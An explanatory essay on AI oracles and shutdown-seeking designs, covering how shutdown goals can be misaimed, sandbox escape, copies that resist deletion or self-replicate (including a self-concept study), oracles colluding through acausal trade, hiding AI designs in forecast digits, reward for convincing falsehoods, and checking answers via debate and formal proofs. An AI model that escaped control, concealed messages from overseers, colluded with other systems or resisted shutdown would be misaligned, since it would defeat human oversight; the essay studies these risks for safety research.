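A system that can't break out may still spend its time trying. Suppose it wants to shut down as soon as possible, and the task that would earn its shutdown takes ten hours. It could first spend an hour looking for a way out, with a probability *p* of finding one. Its expected wait is then

1 + (1 − *p*) × 10 = 11 − 10*p* hours,

which is less than ten only if *p* is above 0.1. If each failed search makes the next one less promising, the system soon gives up and starts work. Conitzer expects designers to be able to arrange this, and thinks that companies will have a strong incentive to build systems that make such decisions well.

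The threshold depends on the length of the task. If the task takes 1,000 hours, an hour's search is worthwhile at any probability above 0.001. So a system with a large research project has reason to test its sandbox much more thoroughly than one answering a short question. Some companies might also leave out the shutdown goal just to avoid losing a little working time.

### Learning the wrong goal

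All of this assumes that training produces a system that wants to be shut down. Goldstein and Robinson point out that a system rewarded for pressing a shutdown button may come to value pressing it for its own sake. It would then have a reason to disconnect the button so it could keep pressing it. It might also learn to maximise the number of times it shuts down, which would require somebody to keep turning it on. A commenter on *Self-shutdown AI* suggested that the system might learn to prefer all switches to be off, and destroy anything that could be used to build a successor.

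A commenter on the draft of *Shutdown-seeking AI* expected a different failure in a system trained on many kinds of task. The system would press the button in the simple training world where pressing earned a reward, but in any other setting it would detect the difference and never look for a button. Goldstein replied that designers can give some systems their goals in plain English. The commenter was unconvinced because such systems are still language models that learned their behaviour from data.

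Rewarding progress towards shutdown could also go wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) illustrates why with a simple model. An agent has to wait a long time, then pass through an undesirable intermediate state to reach its goal, after which the wait begins again. Suppose the wait lasts 100 steps, the goal is worth 20, and training has mistakenly given the intermediate state a reward of 1. The whole cycle earns 21 in 102 steps, or about 0.2 a step. Staying in the intermediate state earns 1 a step, so the agent never goes on to the goal.

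A shutdown-seeking system can shut down only once, but it can stay near the button for many steps. If the designers give it 100 points for shutting down and, to speed up training, 1 point for every step near the button, it gains by waiting there when it expects to have more than 100 steps.

This kind of mistake may be hard to correct. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that a system that wants to be shut down may resist having that goal removed, because losing it would make shutdown less likely. They also list failures that their proposal does little to prevent. A system with some other goal might behave well in tests so that people release it, and a system that at first wanted to be shut down might later lose that goal.

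This makes an untriggered tripwire hard to interpret. The makers would see the same thing whether the system lacks the dangerous ability or has it but doesn't want to shut down.

### Losing a system that people depend on

The safeguard could also work as designed at a very bad time. Conitzer imagines a powerful system that never manages to break out and is so helpful that people come to depend on it, perhaps for their survival. The system later finds a way to shut itself down.

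People could go back to an earlier, slightly less capable system if the damage was not too immediate. But if the system got out by using a widely publicised discovery, earlier systems might be able to use it too. Conitzer recommends puzzles that a system either solves straight away or never solves, so that it is unlikely to succeed after years of service. People would be much safer if they didn't depend on a single system, but the design can't stop them from doing so.

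### Indifference instead of desire

*Existential Indifference* proposes that a system should neither seek nor avoid its own end. Take two states of the world, *s* and *s*′, that are identical except that the system is running in *s* and off in *s*′. Let *U* be the total value that the system places on a state, and *G* the amount of its final goal that it achieves there. The preprint's condition is

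*U*(*s*) − *U*(*s*′) = *G*(*s*) − *G*(*s*′).

The system values staying on only as far as this helps it achieve its goal. If staying on would let an oracle make three additional accurate forecasts, then it values staying on as much as those three forecasts. Corrigibility aims to make a system defer to people, whereas this proposal removes any desire to stay on for its own sake. The system doesn't want to be shut down either, so it has no reason to threaten people into doing it.

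The preprint acknowledges that this removes only self-interested motives for deception. The system may still deceive people, or resist a shutdown it considers unjustified, because it expects staying on to further its goal. The delivery driver who cares only about his pay already meets the condition, and he still has a reason to leave his phone off.

To deal with this, the preprint suggests counting reward over one episode at a time and rewarding the system for helping people to replace it. It also suggests forbidding the system from including its own existence in its plans. But a capable system might evade that rule by planning for "task continuity" instead, a problem the preprint leaves open.

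## What counts as shut down when a system can be copied?

The designs so far treat the oracle as one machine with one switch. But a language model consists of weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and anyone who has the file of weights can run a second copy on another computer. Designers who give a system the goal of being shut down therefore have to specify what counts as shutting it down.

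| What must end | What the system has reason to do | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|
| One computation | Nothing, because it ends by itself within moments | Everything else |
| One running program | Close that program | Other running copies and the stored weights |
| One file of weights | Delete the file | Copies of the file, and programs that have already loaded it |
| Every copy | Find and destroy copies, including other people's | The data and code for training it again |
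| The means of rebuilding it | Disable anyone who could train or restart it | Nothing that could bring it back |

A commenter who writes as Gwern raised this problem under the forum draft of *Shutdown-seeking AI*. His example was AutoGPT, a program that calls a language model repeatedly and uses the result of one call in the next. Each call is a single calculation that predicts a fragment of text, and it ends before the program uses the result. Between calls, the model isn't running, though the program around it is. If a company rents out the model over the internet, the agent can't reach the weights to delete them.

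People also make variants of a model by compressing its weights, averaging them with another model's or training them further. Gwern argued that there is no fact about which variants are the same system. The strictest test counts none of them as the same system, because they compute different functions, so a system whose only goal was to shut itself down would leave them all running. A looser test would include any variant that would harm people if left on. But a system that could reliably recognise such harm would already have solved a harder problem than shutdown, and its makers would hardly need the shutdown goal.

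Goldstein replied that shutdown is easier to define for "generative agents", which keep a running plain-English record of what they observe and plan. Such an agent could count as off once it stops adding to the record. He also expected any agent with human-level general intelligence to have an idea of what counts as itself, and the goal could refer to that idea.

Gwern answered that an agent could lock the record and keep the same notes in temporary memory. It could also act on a record that never changes, for example by running a script that breaks into other computers and uploads copies of itself. Goldstein and Robinson's other definition, computing power below a set threshold, has a similar gap. If the threshold is 5 units and the agent spreads its work over 100 programs that use 4 units each, every program counts as off while the agent uses 400 units.

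Gwern's objection seems right for agents connected to the internet. It is weaker for an oracle in a sealed box, because if the box holds the only copy, operators can define shutdown as the machine having no power. That definition no longer works once they keep a backup or another company runs the same model.

### What a model takes itself to be

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tested whether a model's idea of itself affects which endings it accepts. They trained versions of five publicly available models on 1,200 short exchanges stating what "I" refers to: the model's weights, its current running program, its family of related models, its objective or its preferences, depending on the version. The exchanges explained when that thing would cease to exist but expressed no wish to preserve it.

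Hao and Ho then asked the models to approve or reject a maintainer's plan to end one of these things. Models that had learned to identify with their weights rejected deleting them 45 percentage points more often than the original models did. Models that had learned to identify with their running program rejected ending it 52 points more often. The increase was only 8 points for models that had learned to identify with their objective. The models mostly became more willing to accept changes to things they did not identify with.

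Another plan was to shut the model down, delete its weights and give its work to a replacement. The table shows how often the models approved.

| What the model identifies with | Replacement is an identical copy | Replacement is an unrelated model |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 47% | 58% |
| Its weights | 74% | 18% |
| Its running program | 11% | 5% |

So a model that identifies with its weights is fairly easy to switch off as long as a copy survives. But in 53% of answers, these models also approved an extra copy of themselves that served no practical purpose, compared with 15% for the original models.

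The models only chose between written options and could not act on their choices, and nobody had given them the goal of shutting down. The results still suggest that it is risky to let a system decide what counts as itself. If a system with the goal of being shut down identified with its weights, closing its program would not meet that goal.

### Copies that share a goal

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that courts will have to tell AI agents apart by their goals, because an agent has no body and its goals may not belong to any one model or running program.

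They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and a public that always blames Anna. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna doesn't deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as *either* gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes so that Betty can carry on. To deter the twins, a court has to treat them as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

If two copies of an oracle share a goal, one can risk being shut down because the other can still pursue it, so the operator needs a kill button that can stop both.

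If copies of a shutdown-seeking system share the goal that at least one of them be off, the first shutdown achieves it for all of them, and the others have no reason to shut down when they become dangerous. If they want every copy to be off, each has a reason to find the others and shut them down. The published version of *Shutdown-seeking AI* warns in a footnote that a system that believed it was identical with all its copies might try to destroy the world to make sure they were all off. It adds that a system might also think it dies whenever it splits in two, or even whenever it changes.

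### Never running again

Someone may also turn the system back on. A commenter on the draft suggested that a system that cared about shutting down only once might arrange to be restarted, and would then have no shutdown goal to restrain it. A system that valued every shutdown might take control of both switches and turn itself off and on forever. One that wanted to stay off might destroy itself so completely that nobody could restore it. Another commenter described a system that starts a nuclear war so that nobody is left to repair or power it.

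In the earlier example, the system did better by pressing its button, with a 1% chance of revival, than by trying to take control first, with a 10% chance of failure. But suppose it counts every stored copy as itself, and each copy has an independent 1% chance of somebody starting it. With *n* copies, the chance that at least one runs again is

1 − 0.99^*n*.

This is 9.6% for ten copies, 10.5% for eleven and 18.2% for twenty. With eleven or more copies, the system does better by taking control, and popular models have far more copies than that.

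It seems much safer to give the system the goal of ending only its current run. The system then has no reason to prevent an operator from restoring the same saved copy for each question. If other copies with the same weights are running elsewhere, each has the goal of ending its own run. The remaining danger comes from variants that have lost this goal through further training, and the system has no reason to stop them.

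### Helpers that outlive their builder

A system with the goal of being shut down may build other AIs that lack that goal. Goldstein and Robinson imagine a system that people will shut down only after it has produced enough paperclips. The system builds specialised AIs to do parts of the work. One of these AIs could be dangerous if it lacked the shutdown goal, and it could still be running after its builder had shut down. Conitzer worries that a system might also release powerful AIs before it shuts down, to make sure that its shutdown has worked.

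Goldstein and Robinson reply that a system that builds helpers would face the same problem as human designers. A helper might learn the wrong goal, or pursue the right one in an undesirable way, so the system has a reason to make its helpers safe. Because the goal of shutdown suits any task, Goldstein and Robinson expect the system to give its helpers that goal too.

Gwern answered that a system whose only goal is to be shut down has no reason to care what another AI does. Suppose an AI could build a helper that would cut its task from ten hours to two, but that had a 30% chance of escaping a week later. The escape wouldn't affect the builder's goal, because the builder would already be off. Goldstein and Robinson's reply works only for failures that would happen soon enough to delay the builder's own shutdown.

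Another commenter pointed out that the system could keep a helper AI under control without giving it a safe goal. In this example, people ask the system for an AI that can do safety research. The system builds one that wants to escape, stops it from escaping while people check its work, and then gets its shutdown, which leaves nobody with the system's abilities to guard the helper.

Gwern also expected a kind of natural selection. If systems keep producing new versions of themselves, those that lack the shutdown goal survive and produce more versions, even if nobody intends this.

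Hao and Ho's results offer limited support for the idea that a builder would pass on its goal. Hao and Ho asked models to choose a training mix for a more capable successor. Depending on the version, the models favoured their own idea of the self in 67% to 88% of answers. The original models nearly always chose a successor that would follow the operator, but models that identified with their family, objective or preferences did so less than half the time and usually made the successor a continuation of themselves instead.

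A boxed oracle can release a helper only through its answer, for example as a program that the operator runs. Conitzer lists releasing other AIs among the dangerous abilities in his theorem, so any system close to having that ability should already be able to break out of the inner sandbox and reach its off switch.

### Choosing for every run at once

Even a system that cares only about its current run may cooperate with others, depending on its decision theory, its rule for choosing actions based on its beliefs. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players who can't communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets nothing.

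Causal decision theory judges an action only by what it causes. One player's choice can't affect the other's, and defecting earns 1 more whatever the other does, so the theory recommends defecting. But as LessWrong's *acausal trade* points out, two players who reason this way do worse than if they had both cooperated.

Under evidential decision theory, the player's own choice is also evidence about what similar players will do. If the player thinks the other will make the same choice with probability *c*, cooperating is worth 3*c* and defecting is worth *c* + 4(1 − *c*) = 4 − 3*c*, so cooperating is better when *c* is above two thirds. Under functional decision theory, the player makes the choice that would be best if every system running the same reasoning made it. Two exact copies would therefore cooperate, because each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect.

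### Evidence about earlier oracles

A commenter on Armstrong's post *Oracle paper* used this reasoning to show how an oracle might come to give a harmful answer. Let *K* be the set of answers that would make it more likely that all later oracles go free, perhaps because one oracle escapes, takes power and releases the rest. Let *K*\* be the event that some earlier oracle gave such an answer, and *O*(*K*) the event that the present oracle gives one. The danger arises if

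P(*K*\* | *O*(*K*)) > P(*K*\*).

On this argument, if the oracle gives a harmful answer, it should think it more likely that an earlier oracle gave one too, because earlier oracles probably reasoned as it does. It should then also think it more likely that it will be released in the moments before its shutdown. The answer changes the oracle's estimate of what happened but doesn't change the past.

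A counterfactual oracle might have an erasure event in one run in a hundred, score 0.9 for an accurate forecast in those runs, and score 1 for being released. If it assigns release a probability of 0.1% when it prints the forecast and 2% when it prints the harmful answer, the forecast has an expected score of about 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.001 = 0.010, and the harmful answer has an expected score of 0.020. An oracle using evidential decision theory would print the harmful answer, while one using causal decision theory would print the forecast, because its choice would not affect its chance of release.

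The harmful answer is the better option for the system here if it raises the estimated chance of release by more than about 0.9 percentage points. If erasures happened in half of all runs, the increase would have to be about 45 points. Rare erasures save the operator time and money, but they also strengthen this argument.

Another participant imagined an oracle that gives the same harmful answer to every question. Armstrong replied that designers can define the reward to cover a single episode. This rules out planning for later runs, but it doesn't address the argument from evidence, in which the oracle could be released during the current run.

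That promise looks like the weakest part of the argument. Suppose a run lasts one minute, and the oracle is certain that an earlier oracle's answer will free everyone sometime in the next year. If every minute is equally likely, the chance of this happening during its own run is about two in a million, far too low to outweigh the forecast. But that chance would be enough in the simplest design, where the operators switch the oracle off before reading its answer and every output otherwise earns zero.

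### Two oracles that reward each other

In *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*, Armstrong describes a trade between two counterfactual oracles. Each oracle's answer contains a hidden design for an AI that would maximize the *other* oracle's reward. When an erasure keeps people from reading the first oracle's answer, they can usually still read the second's. If they build the AI designed in that answer, it maximizes the first oracle's reward.

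If erasures happen independently in one run in a hundred, honest forecasts that score 0.9 are worth 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 to each oracle. The trade would be worth 0.01 × 0.99 × 1 = 0.0099 if people always built the AI. The oracles could also hide the design in the last digits of their forecasts, which would reduce their accuracy very little.

Building only one oracle doesn't fully solve the problem, because it may not know that it is the only one. The oracle could design an AI that searches for other oracles and rewards those that would have done the same. A participant in the discussion noted that the AI would have to appear in time to affect the score, which he or she at first thought fairly unlikely. Armstrong also said that whether oracles would attempt such a trade depends on their decision theories, their rewards and the security around them.

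Designers also need to do more than make their own oracle use causal decision theory. If that oracle can predict that another oracle will print a harmful design, and that the resulting AI will reward it only for doing the same, its best response is to print a harmful design too. The incentive is causal because the AI could read both answers and reward the oracles accordingly. In *a note on misunderstanding the boundaries of models*, Armstrong uses safe oracles as an example of a result that holds within its model but fails once such trades are possible.

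One commenter described a similar failure that needs no bargaining or goals. Suppose one oracle predicts share prices and another predicts crop yields, each by simulating a world without itself. The share-price oracle's simulation still contains the crop oracle, and vice versa. If the predicted prices encoded a hostile AI that went on to control crop production, that AI could make the yields encode it too. Each oracle's forecast would then be correct for the world it simulates. The commenter suggested having each oracle assume that every process with the same logical structure as itself produces no output, but admitted that such processes are hard to define formally.

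### Helping others to shut down

Conitzer's case of AIs that help one another shut down follows the same logic. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of shutting itself down alone and an 80% chance with help from another AI, and that giving help lowers its own chance by 10 points. Under causal decision theory, it should not help, because helping lowers its chance whatever the others do. Under evidential decision theory, it should help if it is sure that similar systems will choose as it does, because its chance is then 70% if it helps and 50% if it doesn't.

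The argument assumes that there are other AIs in similar positions, that the system expects them to reason as it does, and that they can affect its shutdown. Conitzer grants that this may seem fanciful for today's AI, but thinks people are likely to misjudge how a much more capable system would reason.

His reworded goal, to shut down "without outside help from other AIs", would make such help worthless to the system. Helping other AIs would only lower its chance of success from 50% to 40%, so it would press its own button. But the new wording requires the system to know which AIs are "other". If it regards its copies as itself, their help isn't outside help, so it still has a reason to help them.

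## Why is checking the answer still the weak point?

After an oracle is destroyed, the operator still has its answer and must decide whether to believe it and whether to act on it. He probably asked because he couldn't work out the answer himself. A participant in the forum discussion *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?* said that people need to be able to check the answer even though they needed the AI to find it. How well they can check an answer depends on what they ask.

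### Three kinds of question

A machine can check some answers almost instantly. Suppose the operator asks for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633. Finding 89 and 97 by hand takes a lot of trial and error, but confirming them takes one multiplication. A formal proof has the same advantage because it is written in a language strict enough for a program to check every step.

The operator has to wait for later events to check a forecast or a new drug. A rainfall forecast can be compared with the actual rainfall at the end of the month, but a drug trial may take years and harm some patients. A single outcome is also weak evidence of whether a probability was accurate. If the oracle gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been good. The operator would need a record of many forecasts from the same saved copy of the oracle, and a good record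 on rain wouldn't show that its advice on drugs was reliable.

Strategic advice is hard to check because a government that follows an oracle's plan for avoiding a war never sees what would have happened under the other plans. A design for another AI is just as hard to check, because the new system might behave well in every test and fail later. These are often the questions people most want to ask. One participant in the forum discussion suggested asking how to write a friendly AI, which would be important "if you could trust the answer". A counterfactual oracle's scoring machine doesn't help, because it can score only answers that it can compare with an outcome.

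### True answers that do harm

An answer can be correct and still be dangerous to use. Imagine the operators ask for a pump-control program that takes a 64-bit number as input. The oracle's program works perfectly except that one input makes it erase every file on the computer. There are about 18 billion billion inputs, so a million random tests would have roughly one chance in 18 trillion of finding the bad one. The program would almost certainly pass the tests, and the operators would install it.

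A formal proof could cover every input, but only for the property the operators thought to state. A proof that the program always sets the pump to the right speed doesn't rule out that the program also leaks the plant's passwords. The automatic checker for protein-design programs has the same gap, since a protein can fold into the right shape and still be poisonous.

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of someone designing the cheapest bridge that will survive a certain stress in a simulation. A hostile oracle would suggest changes that looked like improvements but introduced a hidden flaw. The plans would remain dangerous after the oracle was gone, because an engineer who found a mislabelled copy might build a real bridge from them.

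### Nobody left to question

Once the AI has been destroyed, the operators can't ask it to explain a strange answer. They could start a saved copy and show it the answer, but the copy doesn't remember writing it and can only guess at the reasoning. If the original was trying to deceive them, the copy may well try too.

The people asking could request a full explanation along with the answer, but they would have to foresee everything they might want to know. BoMAI's sealed room avoids this problem because the operator can keep asking questions until the episode ends, although each extra exchange gives the system another chance to influence him.

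### Rewarding the answer that looks right

An operator who can't tell whether an answer is true has to judge it by how it looks. If he kills the oracle when an answer looks wrong, or rewards it more when the answer looks right, he gives it a reason to produce convincing answers whether or not they are true.

Suppose he gives the oracle a reward of 1 for any answer he approves of. He approves of an honest answer to a difficult question 70% of the time, because the truth is sometimes surprising, and of a false answer written to please him 95% of the time. The oracle's expected reward is then 0.7 for the honest answer and 0.95 for the false one. If he investigates and gives no reward for the share *d* of false answers that he catches, the expected reward for a false answer falls to 0.95 × (1 − *d*). An honest answer then has a higher expected reward only if he catches more than about 26% of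 the false ones, and he may catch almost none on a question that nobody can check well.

Training on a reviewer's judgements can make the remaining faults harder to find. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes this as a ratchet in a hypothetical scenario by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Developers punish the misbehaviour they catch, which selects for a system that is better at avoiding detection. If 20 answers in 100 have faults and reviewers catch 16, training might eliminate the kinds of fault they notice. The reviewers would then find no faults, even though 4 answers in 100 still had faults of the kinds they miss.

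The post suggests giving the system almost everything it wants, plus a small bonus for good work, as long as what it wants takes few resources to provide and nobody catches it undermining its developers. In the example, the operator could guarantee the oracle a reward of 1 and add 0.05 when he approves of the answer. On average, an honest answer would then be worth 1.035 and an uncaught false one 1.0475. If the oracle lost the whole reward whenever he caught a false answer, he would have to catch only about 1.2% of false answers for honest ones to be worth more.

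This is a large improvement on 26%, but it depends on the oracle wanting something the operator can easily supply. Redwood Research acknowledges that a system might try less hard once its reward is guaranteed, and that the reward wouldn't satisfy a system with more ambitious goals. Finding out what a system wants may also be difficult. When the post's author tried the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, the model generally denied having preferences of its own.

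### Testing with known answers

Operators can mix real questions with ones they already know the answers to. A participant in *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?* proposed this, arguing that the oracle could never distinguish the two. If an oracle lies at random in 1% of its answers, 100 test questions have a 63% chance of exposing at least one lie, and 300 have a 95% chance.

An oracle that lies only when people couldn't know the answer would pass all 300 test questions. The operators can't test it on questions like that because they have nothing to compare its replies with.

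Miller and colleagues describe a game that helps show when good behaviour is evidence of good intentions. There are many doors. One hides a great prize, another hides a small prize, and the rest hide nothing. A player opens two doors in turn, and before each choice an oracle that knows what is behind them suggests one. The player doesn't know whether the oracle is friendly or wants her to lose.

If the prizes are £100 and £10, a hostile oracle has no reason to lead her to the £100, because once it had her trust it could cost her at most £10. So if the first suggestion leads to the £100, she can trust the second. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium, in which the two types of oracle behave differently enough for her to tell them apart.

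Suppose the game also has a trap that costs her £1,000, but only if she opens that door second. A hostile oracle would gladly give her £100 first, so finding the great prize no longer proves anything about the oracle. Test questions are similar, because a hostile oracle loses almost nothing by answering them correctly and may be able to do far more harm with a later answer.

### Practising on chess oracles

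Miller and colleagues propose studying the problem with chess programs, which already play far better than people. An AI player would receive advice from either a friendly oracle or a hostile one. The player would be given the probability of each, but not which oracle was advising it. A hostile oracle would be likely enough that always ignoring the advice would be better than always following it.

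Both oracles would have more computing power than the player. Before each move, they could suggest one or more moves, perhaps with reasons. The player would commit to a move before hearing the advice, and could then keep it or switch to a suggested one. This would let the researchers see whether the advice made a difference.

They would then find out how likely the oracle had to be friendly before the player took any notice of its advice. A threshold of 40% would be worse news than one of 20%. Once the programs had learned to give advice, people could take the player's place.

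The best move in chess can look absurd to a person, so even a friendly oracle might have to choose a weaker move that the person could recognise as good. A hostile oracle could copy anything the friendly one wrote. Miller and colleagues did not run the experiment, and they warn that it wouldn't prepare people for an oracle that could persuade them to act against their own interests.

### One game with two liars

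A small experiment in November 2023 used a similar arrangement with human advisers. *Deception Chess*, a forum post by its organiser, who writes as Zane, describes a game in which a weak player called Alex faced a chess computer while three stronger players advised him in a shared online chat. Two of the advisers had the secret task of making him lose, while the third, Zane, was honest. Alex was rated roughly 800 to 900 and the advisers about 1,500 to 1,600. Zane estimated the computer's rating at 1,200 to 1,300.

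Alex won after about two and a half hours, but he was 70% confident that one of the liars was the honest adviser. He had concentrated on judging the moves instead of working out whom to trust. The advisers suggested many good moves that he wouldn't have thought of, and he found judging a move much easier than inventing one. This supports the hope that people can use advice from a source they don't trust.

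The game is weak evidence for that hope, though. The liar whom Alex trusted most had planned to give good advice for most of the game and then betray him, but the computer played so badly that the game ended before he could. Alex also rejected a strong sacrifice that Zane recommended near the end, because it looked suspicious. Zane wondered afterwards whether he should have held back advice that looked wrong, even when he believed it was right. An operator who rewards an oracle for looking right puts the same pressure on it.

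Zane later wrote that he had organised only two games. The gap in skill was also small compared with the gap between a person and a very capable oracle. In many real decisions, a single piece of bad advice would be enough to cause harm.

Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, studied advice from an actual AI in a dozen games of Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation and war. They adapted CICERO, a system that plays the game better than people, to suggest moves and messages that suited each player's intentions. The advice helped novices compete with experienced players and sometimes beat them. Reading it could help even when players didn't follow it. The games show what people can gain from a better-informed adviser, but because the advice was meant to help, they don't show whether people can protect themselves from a hostile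 one.

### Letting the systems argue

Miller and colleagues also suggest letting a friendly and a hostile oracle debate their recommendations in front of the player. This resembles a safety proposal called debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a less capable judge picks a winner.

This is attractive because the judge may not have to check everything. Suppose one system offers an argument with 1,000 steps, and step 614 is false. The judge couldn't work through all of them, but the other system can point to step 614, which he may be able to check himself. A system that expects its opponent to find an error has less reason to include one.

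This works less well when no single step is clearly wrong. A bad plan for a company might rest on 50 estimates, each slightly too optimistic, and the judge would have to weigh them all. The opponent must also have a reason to expose the error. Two systems that both stood to gain from the same false answer could stage a disagreement about something harmless.

Zane's game was an informal debate of this kind, and the judge won without identifying the honest side. On move 21, Zane recommended a queen move that one of the liars privately thought was best. The liar pretended to worry that the queen might get trapped, and Alex played something safer. Computer analysis later showed that the queen really could have been trapped, so the lie had saved Alex from a mistake that might have lost the game.

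Persuasiveness could matter more than the facts when the judge understands little of the subject. An operator who reads a single oracle's answer hears only one side, whereas in a debate an equally persuasive opponent can at least reply. But debate requires both systems to keep running while they argue, which exposes the operator to them for longer than one short answer would.

### What a formal proof settles

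An operator doesn't have to trust an oracle if a machine can check the proofs it supplies. In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, Sarma and Hay (2017) proposed research on oracles limited to mathematics. They wanted to connect programs that do calculations, such as solving equations, with programs that check proofs. They also worried that a more general AI could exploit flaws in the calculating program to give answers that people would struggle to verify.

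Writing a formal proof has often been harder than even the most rigorous ordinary mathematics, because every step has to follow strictly from stated axioms. AI can now do much of this work. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model took about 88 hours to produce a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Formalising and verifying it took another 17 hours.

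In August 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results and had its model write a formal proof of each in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs (OpenAI, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*). The company's next large release had a much less complete set of proofs. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems and withdrew three within a day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It had chosen the manuscripts from its model's work on roughly 4,000 problems (International Business Times, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*).

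The three withdrawals came from one wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. These 17 papers make up about 2.4% of the release, but it is too early to know how many errors there are, because mathematicians may need months or years to review a major result.

Even in mathematics, where answers are easiest to check, an AI can produce them much faster than people can verify them. Only about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's 700 AI mathematical works came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was worried about the proofs that hadn't been verified in Lean. Roland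 Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI slop" and would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him.

People also have to check whether a Lean proof matches the written paper. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes solution doesn't, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does contain a correct solution, and OpenAI suggested that its models may have found two different proofs. But someone who reads the paper may not be reading the argument that was verified.

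A more serious mismatch can arise between the formal statement and what people meant. Lean checks that a conclusion follows from the definitions and axioms in the code. Suppose an oracle proves that every "approved" reactor design will survive an earthquake, but defines "approved" so narrowly that no design qualifies. The statement is true because no approved design exists to fail, so the proof would pass, and an engineer has to notice that the definition is useless.

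To prove that a new AI system is safe, the operators would need a formal definition of safe behaviour, and writing one is much of the problem they hoped the oracle would solve. Formal proof is the strongest check available for mathematics and precisely specified software, but it helps little with strategic advice.

### Asking more than one oracle

Operators could ask several oracles the same question and compare the answers. Agreement is stronger evidence that an answer is correct if the oracles make their mistakes independently.

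Suppose a question has ten possible answers and two oracles are each right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong answers, both are right in 81% of cases and both give the same wrong answer in about 0.11%. When they agree, they are therefore wrong about once in 730 cases. If the oracles are copies that always make the same mistakes, they always agree and are wrong once in ten cases. Rerunning a destroyed oracle from its saved copy is mostly like this second case, because the copy tends to repeat the original's mistakes.

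Different models are more useful, but an operator who can't check the answer may not know what to do when they disagree. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, asked ChatGPT, running GPT-5.6 Sol, about the October manuscripts. In Superinteressante's *“Matematicalipse”?*, she reports that it called at least one prominent result a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. This is a good reason to look closely at the paper, but it doesn't show that the paper is wrong, because the model's criticism also needs checking.

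A hostile oracle can exploit the comparison too. It can lie safely if it expects the others to tell the same lie, but it must answer truthfully to avoid suspicion if it expects them to do so, as the operators want. Two oracles that share a goal or reason in the same way might arrive at the same lie without communicating.

### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only choose from a fixed list of answers. In the most extreme version, it can only answer yes or no. The operators estimate the length of the shortest message that could persuade someone to release the oracle, and allow only shorter answers. If the list really contains no such message, the oracle can't give one, however much it would gain by escaping.

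People read these answers before the oracle gets its reward, so the design doesn't need erasure events. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking which company's shares will do best over the next week. If the list contains |*L*| companies and the oracle's choice finishes in position *r*, its reward is

(|*L*| − *r*) / (|*L*| − 1).

With five companies, the oracle earns 1 if its choice comes first, 0.5 if it comes third and 0 if it comes last.

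But investors may react to the answer. For example, without any announcement, company A's shares might rise by 5%, B's by 4% and C's by 1%. If naming a company adds half a percentage point to its rise, naming B brings its rise to only 4.5%, so the oracle earns the most by naming A. If naming a company adds two points, naming B brings its rise to 6%, above A's 5%. The oracle then earns the full reward for naming either A or B, and its answer determines which of them rises the most.

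Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not people hear it. They call these "top answer preserving". The worst questions let the oracle make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

As in Armstrong's contest, the operators could ask the oracle which research project on a list would do best, and reward it according to how far judges thought its choice had outperformed a random one. But the oracle would then have a reason to choose the project that would most impress the judges, which may not be the one that works best.

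A short answer can also be false or harmful. If the operators ask whether a drug is safe, a wrong "yes" could kill people. If they ask whether to run a program that another AI has written, "yes" might release that AI. A participant in *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?* said that a question's safety depends on the rest of the setup, including what people do with the answer. So the operators can't declare an answer safe until they know which question it will answer.

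Checking also conflicts with other remedies, such as limiting the length of the answer. A five-bit answer has no room for a proof, an explanation or a reply to an objection. A shorter answer gives the oracle less opportunity to manipulate the operator, but it also gives the operator less evidence for judging whether the answer is correct.

### Two halves of a dangerous answer

Dividing a long answer into short ones doesn't make it safe. A bit is a choice between two possibilities, so five bits distinguish 32 answers and ten bits distinguish 1,024. Suppose the operators believe that no five-bit message can do harm, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so they ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five.

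Suppose each oracle expects a reward of 0.9 for an honest half, and a certain ten-bit message would get both of them released, which is worth 1 to each. If the first oracle prints its half of that message, it gets 1 if the second completes the message, which happens with probability *c*. If the second answers honestly instead, the combined answer is wrong and the first gets nothing. So the first oracle does better by printing the dangerous half when *c* is above 0.9. Two copies of the same system might each be almost certain that the other would make the same choice.

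Armstrong and O'Rourke allow the split only if the operators can check the first half separately. The operators must run the first oracle, check its half, reward it and terminate it before they start the second. A dangerous first half would fail the check and earn no reward, and the operators would have no reason to ask for the rest. Each oracle must also pursue only the reward for its own answer.

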